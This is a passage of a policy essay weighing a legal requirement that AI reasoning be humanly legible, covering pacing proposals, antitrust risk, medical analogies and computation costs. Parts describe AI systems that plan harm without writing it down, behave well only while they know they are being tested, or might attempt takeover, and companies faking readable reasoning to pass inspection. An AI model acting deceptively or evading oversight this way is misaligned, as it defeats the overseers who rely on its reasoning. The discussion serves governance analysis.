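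However, even a prompt and fair judge can't approve a method that doesn't exist. Lenders had been giving reasons for decades before anyone asked them to explain a neural network, but no developer has yet shown that it can give a complete account of how a frontier model reached an answer. If that is impossible, developers will be as unable to meet the condition as the utilities were, even though developers control their own research.

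California also had substitutes for the plants it didn't build. Penn reports that solar, wind, hydroelectric and geothermal power supplied 70% of the electricity generated in the state last year. California imports about a quarter of the electricity it uses, and its utilities own part of a nuclear plant near Phoenix, Arizona. The moratorium limited reactor construction in the state but didn't cap its supply of electricity, or even of nuclear electricity. A state that restricted only the building of illegible AI would get a similar result, because people there could still use models built elsewhere. An international rule that also covered use would remove that option.

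## The case for supporting a requirement because it slows AI

Some people would support a legibility requirement even if it held back the strongest AI systems for years, as California's condition held back nuclear reactors. They accept that following what AI systems do may mean giving up some capability, and some of them want AI to slow down anyway.

Mustafa Suleyman accepts that people will have to give up some AI capability to stay in control. He said so in November 2025, when Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under his leadership, although he also called himself an accelerationist who wanted to go as fast as possible. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that part of the concern was that people can't communicate in the lists of numbers that models compute with. Suleyman called giving up capability "a very tough tradeoff"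 because, he said, people had never before had to hold back an invention in this way. California, however, had been holding back nuclear reactors for almost fifty years.

Microsoft may lose less than some rivals by trading capability for reasoning that humans can follow. Albergotti argues that Microsoft's business customers "would be happy with average intelligence with superhuman reliability." Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes systems that specialise in fields such as medicine and have limited autonomy. A hospital might well prefer a system that explains its diagnoses to a slightly better one that doesn't. But Suleyman doesn't argue that slower progress is good in itself, and would presumably welcome a tool that made the trade unnecessary.

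The blogger Peter McCluskey proposed a law requiring explanations while looking for an alternative to an AI pause. He distrusts the popular demand for lenders to explain their decisions because he suspects that many of its supporters want somebody to blame for a refusal. He thinks that demand alone wouldn't justify crippling AI progress, but that a law might also reduce the risk from AI systems that deceive people or escape human control.

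McCluskey would have developers test a system's reasons instead of relying on its own account of them. They would use other, well-tested AI systems to change something the first system believes and see whether its answer changes. For example, if it has called a leather oak in a photograph a tree, they might lower its estimate of the plant's height and see whether it now says "bush". This would be much harder with a system that says it has no plan to take over the world. Its answer may depend on whether it expects to succeed, so developers would have to find that belief in its internal numbers and alter it. McCluskey points out that a system made to expect success might then try to take over.

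He concluded that such a law might come close to banning AI progress, or might slow risky approaches more than safe ones. He also expected any actual law to be either so broad that it damaged valuable software or too full of loopholes to work. After considering these difficulties, he gave his own idea only a lukewarm endorsement.

### Systems meant to stay at a human level

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that tried to build a limit on capability into its systems. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems that would play chess well for the same reasons that people do. Engineers would assemble them from parts that each do a piece of reasoning roughly as a person would, and would keep track of any part that nobody understood. Any organisation should be able to replace a person with such a system without behaving very differently.

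Conjecture's limit is stricter than a legibility requirement. A system that discovered the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and explained it clearly could satisfy a legibility requirement, but it would probably exceed Conjecture's limit, because mathematicians had looked for the answer and failed. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) says that these systems would be weaker than superintelligence and adds, "this is the point". The company also expected its approach to be slower and compared it to Deep Blue, which took far more hand-crafted work than AlphaZero and played worse.

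Some readers who commented on *Cognitive Emulation* doubted that holding AI to a human level would limit it much. One pointed out that people could run many copies at high speed. If 10,000 copies each worked fifty times as fast as a person, they would do 500,000 years of human work every year. Other readers thought the systems would arrive too late. One said the plan resembled what AI researchers had tried unsuccessfully before deep learning, and another asked whether it depended on lawmakers banning the alternatives.

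In December 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) presented Conjecture's plans under the new name of cognitive software. The company's demonstration projects for its tool, Tactics, then included a simple text-based game. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent superintelligence from causing human extinction. Conjecture was small and started late, so its experience is poor evidence of what a leading developer could achieve with the same idea. But it suggests that a deliberately limited design will struggle to attract users while developers remain free to sell stronger ones.

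### Slowing the designs that are hardest to oversee

McCluskey's main reason for supporting a law was that explanations should be much harder to produce for systems that think in inhuman concepts than for systems people can hope to understand. Suppose that, without a rule, an opaque design would reach some level of capability in 20 months and a readable one in 24. If a rule adds ten months of work to the opaque design and two to the readable one, they take 30 and 26 months. The first system to reach that level then arrives six months later than it would have without the rule, and it is one that people can oversee. For someone worried about losing control of AI, the change in order may matter more than the delay.

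However, opacity is an imperfect guide to danger. Nobody can read AlphaZero's reasons for its moves, but it only plays board games. A language model that clearly explains to a criminal how to break into a bank's computers is legible but dangerous. Conjecture admits that its approach would do nothing about malicious users. And as the silent planner showed, a model can look legible in ordinary use yet be able to plan something harmful without writing it down.

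A rule could limit danger directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that independent assessors might eventually enforce a limit on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient, and the rule would not restrict AlphaZero. But the assessors would have to estimate the risk, which Lifland and colleagues concede is subjective. It is easier to test whether a reader can find out why a model gave an answer.

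Opacity therefore seems a reasonable proxy for the danger that a capable system will pursue aims its overseers don't know about. Lawmakers could make it a better proxy by applying the rule only to general-purpose models. They would still need other laws to deal with misuse.

### A slowdown that could end by itself

Anyone who proposes a pause has to say when it should end. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That date would be nine years too late if researchers learned to understand and control such systems by 2031, and too early if they still hadn't learned by 2040. A legibility requirement doesn't need an end date, because it excludes a system only until people can follow its reasoning. It also gives developers a commercial reason to work on interpretability.

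This argument works only if the requirement is worded so that developers can do more as people get better at understanding AI reasoning. A ban on latent architectures would stay in force however well people could read them. Even a well-worded rule might limit AI permanently, since there may be reasoning that nobody can learn to follow.

KatjaGrace (2026) would probably not be much troubled by that. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she argues that the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it, and that badly designed rules will mostly just slow AI down. She also thinks a halt in AI development would be unlikely to last an extremely long time, because people don't forget about something so valuable. California's moratorium is some evidence against this, but AI developers would probably push much harder to resume than the state's power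 companies have.

For people who want AI to slow down, a bigger drawback may be that the requirement could stop slowing it too soon. An interpretability breakthrough next year might let humans follow the reasoning of every leading model before companies could stop spies from stealing those models, and before governments had done anything about job losses. The requirement would slow AI only until overseers could understand it, and there is no reason to expect the rest of society to be ready by then.

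### Who has to prove what

A legibility requirement makes a company show that people can follow a model's reasoning before releasing it. Without one, the company can release the model unless someone shows a good reason to stop it. The difference matters when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose ten models are tested for whether people can follow their reasoning, and three pass, two fail, and five have unclear results. Developers can release eight of the models if critics have the burden of proof, but only three if developers have it.

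Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes a broader version of this idea, in which a company must convince outside auditors that its model is safe. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. In the example, if auditors accepted four of the five unclear cases, developers would release seven models instead of eight, and all seven would have official approval.

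Westover also thinks this kind of rule may slow AI too late. Drivers heading for a cliff shouldn't plan to stop just short of the edge, even if they know exactly where it is, because the brakes may work less well than they expect. But he allows that such a rule could also cause too long a pause. He prefers cruder measures that need less judgement, such as barring companies from using any model for AI research until it is six months old.

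Legibility is easier to test than safety in general. An auditor can add a hint to a question, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and check whether people reading the model's reasoning notice the hint's influence. If readers miss it in thirty of a hundred trials, the company can hardly claim that people can follow the model's reasoning. But the auditor still has to decide how many misses are acceptable and whether the result would hold for influences the auditor didn't test. The pressure to be lenient would be the same as in Westover's case, and it would be greatest for the most valuable models.

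### Whether a requirement is easier to pass than a pause

A law that lets people find out why an AI system did something sounds much less drastic than a law that stops companies from building AI. It could appeal to people who were refused loans, businesses that want reliable software and people who fear superintelligence. McCluskey, who wanted an alternative to a pause, saw promise in combining these motives. But he thought that strong laws on explanations were not politically feasible at the time, and that supporters should prepare laws that could pass after some unexpected alarm.

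The requirement's political advantage over an open slowdown has since shrunk. Lifland and colleagues report that in July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that pacing is popular in Washington and San Francisco but that nobody knows what it means in practice. Opponents can therefore accuse pacing's supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits it wouldn't bring.

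A legibility requirement has the same problem. Lawmakers might all vote for AI that "people can follow", some expecting a readable paragraph with each decision and others a ban on neuralese. They would discover this disagreement when the rule first blocked a valuable model. By then, companies would have strong reasons to lobby for the loosest reading, so campaigners could easily end up with a law that hardly slows AI.

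They could try to prevent that by saying early that they want the strict reading and accept the delay. The requirement would then lose some of the broad appeal that made it attractive, but if they hid their aim, critics would be right to accuse them of seeking a disguised pause. McCluskey, at least, stated his aim openly.

### How much time a soft pause buys

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic provided a real example of a developer waiting until it met a condition. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had, and used the time to work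 on both. The delay worked in the same way as a soft pause, although the condition was unrelated to legibility. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's postponement of one training run may have given the world very little extra time. The AI Futures Project estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though he thinks this is slightly too low. On that estimate, every two or three weeks of waiting delayed dangerous capabilities by about one day. Anthropic's other research continued, so its staff could keep improving their methods with help from the models they already had, and start the delayed run with better ones.

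Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Repeated waits of this kind do more than a single delay, according to the AI Futures Project's estimates:

| Measure | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
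| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The total delay is longer than 60 days because the wait recurs, and each wait slows the research that leads to the next model. It isn't many times longer because researchers use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait. Both sets of estimates depend on one group's model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

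None of these measures requires legible reasoning, but *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists avoiding neuralese among the safeguards that slow AI by making developers use computation less efficiently. The length of the delay depends on *k*, the number of times as much computation a legible design needs. If the best models reason in readable text anyway, *k* is 1 and a ban on neuralese causes no delay. On the figures given earlier, a ban on looping would delay AI by between five weeks and three and a half months, and requiring English instead of IBM's invented codes might delay it by up to three and a half years.

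Those figures assume that the supply of computation doubles every year. If AI systems improved their own algorithms fast enough to double what developers got out of their computers every three months, a *k* of 2 would delay progress by three months instead of a year. The soft pause would get shorter as progress sped up, unless the rule also slowed the AI systems doing the research.

So supporters can't promise developers that legibility will be a small burden and also promise campaigners that it will delay AI by years. If *k* stays close to 1, the requirement is worth having for oversight, but it won't slow AI down much.

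### What changes when the rule binds everyone

Suppose three companies will reach a dangerous capability in 20, 21 and 23 months. If only the leader waits three months, the second company reaches it in month 21, so the capability arrives just one month later and the cautious company loses its lead. If a rule makes all three wait three months, no company reaches it before month 23, and their order stays the same. Suleyman recognises this collective action problem. He notes that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, and says that solving the problem will take coordination between companies and governments.

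A binding rule could also cover more of a company's work than Anthropic's delay did. It could apply to every new model, including prototypes and the models that help with research, so a company couldn't make up the lost time by continuing to experiment with models whose reasoning nobody can follow. The rule would need inspectors, because a company might obey it on most of its computers and secretly train a latent reasoner on the rest. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to disclose how they use all their computation, and independent auditors to verify the disclosures.

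They estimate that limiting companies to using 15% of their computation to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid acceleration they expect from automated AI research by about a year. That is more than a hundred times the effect of Anthropic's delay, although the estimates concern different milestones. A legibility requirement might slow AI by more or less than the 15% limit, and lawmakers couldn't know which in advance. If lawmakers want a one-year delay, limiting computation is a more direct way to get it.

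Amodei wants binding federal rules too. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement, since American companies don't have a long enough lead over Chinese ones.

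The value of a year's delay also depends on what developers do with it. Under a limit on computation, they could spend the time looking for ways to train the same opaque designs more efficiently. Under a legibility requirement that could be lifted, they would gain most by learning to understand those designs or to build readable ones that work as well. They would also gain by finding a loophole, which might be quicker.

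## The case for opposing a requirement because it slows AI

People who oppose a requirement for readable reasoning because it slows AI disagree about whether AI should slow down. Some think the delay would lead to deaths or let less careful developers take the lead. Others would welcome a slowdown but think the requirement is a dishonest or ineffective way to bring it about.

### The opaque surgeon

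In the *Wired* opinion piece *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*, Weinberger (2018) wanted to keep the benefits of machine learning without sacrificing its intelligence. Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* summarises a longer version of the argument. When people build a model by hand, they reduce the variables to a number they can understand. Deep learning is useful because it can handle far more, so simplifying a network until people can follow it removes the reason for using it. For example, a doctor's rule for predicting heart attacks might use six measurements, while a network might use six thousand and find that two harmless-looking ones are dangerous together.

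Extra complexity doesn't always make a model more accurate. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO, Google and several universities sponsored a competition to predict which borrowers would default. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they didn't think an interpretable model could be accurate. In a statement for US senators, Rudin reports that new algorithms later produced models for the same data that were as accurate as deep learning and fit on an index card. But simple rules tend to do well on tables of data such as loan files, so Weinberger may still be right about images and language.

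Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2020 post on Twitter. He imagined a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90% of patients, and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. With a ban, 100 fewer people would be cured out of every 1,000 patients. If a million people a year needed the operation, and requiring reasoning that humans can follow delayed the AI surgeon by three years, 300,000 fewer people would be cured.

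Hinton had already opposed such rules in 2018, in an interview quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. He also thinks people hold machines to a standard they don't meet themselves. University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* describes his example of a handwritten number, which both people and neural networks can read without being able to explain how.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. London also warned that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because of a theory about how cancer recurs, until trials showed the theory was false. According to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023),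 in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless somebody can show patients gain enough to offset the lost accuracy.

### What a trial can't measure

These medical examples depend on someone having measured the results. In a trial with 1,000 patients per group, chance would typically shift the gap between the two surgeons by about one and a half percentage points, so a ten-point gap would be unmistakable.

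A rare failure is much harder to detect. If the AI surgeon made a fatal mistake once in 10,000 operations, a trial with 1,000 patients would have a 90% chance of missing it. This hardly matters for a surgeon, because each mistake kills one patient and the extra cures far outweigh that harm. But suppose an opaque system saves 100,000 lives a year and could also cause a disaster that kills 100 million people. It does more good than harm, on average, only if the chance of the disaster is below one in a thousand per year. People would have to use the system for about 3,000 years without a disaster to establish that with 95% confidence from experience alone.

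Deception makes trials even less informative. Aspirin works the same way inside and outside a trial, but a capable AI system may recognise that it is in a trial and behave well until the trial ends. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) makes a related reply to the comparison with drugs. How much somebody needs to understand a tool depends on how it can fail. Hospitals, for example, let only specialists operate X-ray machines because these machines can fail in ways that people want to control.

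Hatherley and colleagues add that an accurate system may not produce better results for patients, because doctors have to act on its advice. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time. If an opaque system is right 95% of the time but doctors follow it in only half of cases, they will be right 87.5% of the time. If an interpretable system is right 92% of the time and doctors follow it in 90% of cases, they will be right about 91% of the time. However, doctors might learn to trust the opaque system after seeing its record. The argument also doesn't apply to Hinton's surgeon, which performs the operation itself instead of giving advice that doctors could ignore.

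After the replies to Hinton and London, there is still a strong case for exempting narrow systems whose results people can measure and whose failures stay small, but a much weaker one for exempting general-purpose agents. An opponent of the requirement could answer that a general-purpose model might discover a drug that no narrow system would find, and that a trial can test the drug however the model discovered it. This is a good reason to prefer Microsoft's December condition, which restricts only an opaque model's autonomy, to the company's clause forbidding neuralese.

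### Losing ground to rivals

A requirement that binds one developer may only change which developer is ahead. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Felstead also cites a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, calling for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

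How much ground a developer loses by complying alone depends on *k*. If the supply of computation doubles every year, a developer with a six-month lead can comply alone and stay ahead as long as *k* is below about 1.4. With a two-month lead, *k* has to be below about 1.12. On the earlier estimates, a developer with a six-month lead could give up looping and stay ahead, but it could not do the same with invented codes like IBM's if they save as much at the frontier. A country that imposes the requirement only on its own developers could lose ground to foreign developers in the same way.

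An agreement answers the argument from rivals if no party gains by breaking it. In this invented example, two companies choose between legible and opaque designs. The figures are one company's profits in billions of dollars, minus its expected losses from accidents with opaque systems.

| | Rival builds legible systems | Rival builds opaque systems |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds legible systems | 50 | 13 |
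| Company builds opaque systems | 73 | 35 |

Each company earns more by building opaque systems, whatever its rival does. If both do, each earns $35 billion when it could have earned $50 billion. If they agree to build only legible systems, either company can gain $23 billion by breaking the agreement, so the expected penalty has to be higher than that to deter this. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $46 billion. If they catch nine out of ten, about $26 billion is enough.

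So a legibility agreement needs good inspectors and serious penalties, and it has to include every developer close enough to take the lead. In the essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic says that a credible pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Most of this applies to a legibility agreement too. Without one, a rival that overtakes the careful developer may be unable to control the system that put it ahead, which is little consolation to the careful developer because an accident might harm everybody.

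### A limit under another name

The argument from candour concerns people who want to slow AI but present the rule purely as oversight. Most voters would probably agree that an AI system should be able to explain itself. They might answer differently if asked whether a new cancer treatment should arrive two years later to give society more time to prepare for AI. If the rule delays the treatment and nobody has raised that question, the public misses a debate it ought to have.

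A legibility requirement secretly meant to slow AI may also do that badly, because campaigners couldn't adjust the rule to get the delay they wanted without revealing their aim. If an email came out in which they called legibility a convenient way to slow the industry, people might stop believing honest claims about monitoring as well.

Critics already look for hidden motives in AI safety proposals, although they often suspect a commercial one. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter regulation would protect Anthropic from competition, much as an expensive approval process for generic drugs would protect the drug companies that designed it. The summary of Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the leading companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration also criticized the request, according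 to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Being open about wanting a limit doesn't remove these suspicions. When Amodei openly proposed mandatory testing and other strict rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. It also isn't dishonest for people to support one rule for different reasons, as the Supreme Court recognised when it declined to look for California's true motive. A requirement that is worth having for oversight doesn't become a bad rule because some supporters also like the delay. Those supporters could answer most of the objection by publishing an estimate of the delay they expect.

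### Whether a joint commitment would be legal

Companies that openly agree to slow down also risk being sued. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down and leaders of the other companies publicly agreed.

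The plaintiffs object to rival companies agreeing among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that a company may slow down by itself, or ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

A joint legibility commitment could attract a similar lawsuit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output. Microsoft's code involves no agreement with a competitor, but a promise among five companies not to build models that reason in neuralese would be an agreement.

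The companies could defend the commitment as a quality standard, since it wouldn't limit how many models they may sell or when. They could also argue that customers gain from being able to inspect a product's reasoning, which is an ordinary competitive benefit. The plaintiffs would reply that the companies had agreed to withhold their strongest products. This reply would be weak if legible designs could match those products at slightly higher cost, but the commitment would look much more like a restriction of output if no finite *k* were enough to match them.

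Hubinger's gate may be riskier if companies adopt it together. Felstead analyses a similar scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. A formal agreement to do this risks automatic condemnation. The features that would make it work, such as verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement exists. Hubinger's gate would stop only the company whose model failed, which should make it somewhat easier to defend.

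Safety may not be an adequate defence under antitrust law. In 1978, an engineering association argued before the Supreme Court that it barred its members from competing on price because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, but that a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against taking the risk. A company that lost could have to pay three times the damages.

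Legal risk partly weakens the argument from candour. If executives wrote that they wanted a legibility standard to slow the AI race, plaintiffs would quote them in court, so companies have a reason to talk only about oversight.

A statute would largely solve the problem, because companies that obey a binding law aren't conspiring. It would also force the public debate that a private agreement avoids. Without a statute, companies could ask the authorities for guidance. Most experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance would help. One suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

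### Reasoning written for the inspector

A company that must supply readable reasoning can build a system that reasons readably, or it can have a second model write a plausible account of what an opaque system did. Suppose the first option takes five times as much computation as running the opaque system alone, and the second takes only a tenth more. If inspectors judge only whether the account is clear, a company can pass with either option, but the honest one costs much more. The more computation readable reasoning requires, the more a company saves by faking it, so the incentive to fake is strongest where genuine compliance would slow companies most.

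Medical researchers have worried for years that the reasons a program gives after making a prediction may not be the ones behind it. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) quotes a 2021 *Science* article in which Babic and colleagues call the apparent advantage of such explanations "fool's gold" for this reason. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a program that highlights the parts of a breast scan that most influenced its high-risk rating. The highlighted areas may look relevant, but they give a doctor who disagrees with the rating little reason to change their mind.

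Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish an explanation, which describes how somebody reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives reasons why the judgement is good. The second model in the example would be writing justifications, which might even be sound. But an inspector looking for a hidden aim needs to know how the system reached its plan. If a reassuring justification made the inspector less suspicious, they would be worse off than with no account at all.

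The best reply is to test whether the account helps people predict the system's decisions. An auditor could change some details of a case and ask readers what the system will now decide, with and without the account. If the account raises their accuracy from 60% to 90%, it contains real information, but if their accuracy stays at 60%, the account is no help. A second model whose accounts of the opaque one passed this test would give overseers much of what they wanted from the rule. But if a hidden aim affected one decision in 10,000, readers could predict the other 9,999 correctly and never notice it.

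### Readable systems that are still dangerous

Someone who wants AI development to stop could oppose the same rule for allowing too much. Readable reasoning doesn't stop criminals from misusing a system or a company from using readable agents to design their successors. That research may go just as fast as it would with opaque agents, and may soon produce systems that nobody is ready for.

AI systems may also write more reasoning than people can read. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces over three million words a day, while a person reading for eight hours gets through about 120,000. A company with 1,000 such agents would need about 27,000 people to read everything. In practice, the company would have AI systems do nearly all the reading, and people would have to trust those systems.

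On this view, a legibility requirement could make matters worse, because companies would advertise that their models had passed, and lawmakers might think they had dealt with the danger. People who want a limit on AI should therefore openly ask for one, such as a cap on computation or a limit on capability like the one OpenAI proposed.

Supporters of legibility can reply that a stated cap doesn't help anybody oversee the models below it, some of which may also be dangerous. Lawmakers could adopt both a cap and a legibility requirement, as Microsoft's December report proposes. Inspectors who had spent a few years checking architectures and monitoring would also be better prepared to enforce a pause.

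This reply is weaker if lawmakers are likely to pass only one major AI law in the next few years. An advocate of a pause would then have to guess whether a legibility law would make a stricter one easier to pass or take its place. An openly stated limit on AI would be hard to pass as a federal law. Huamani reports that President Trump, whose signature it would normally need, rejected the September calls for regulation and has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".
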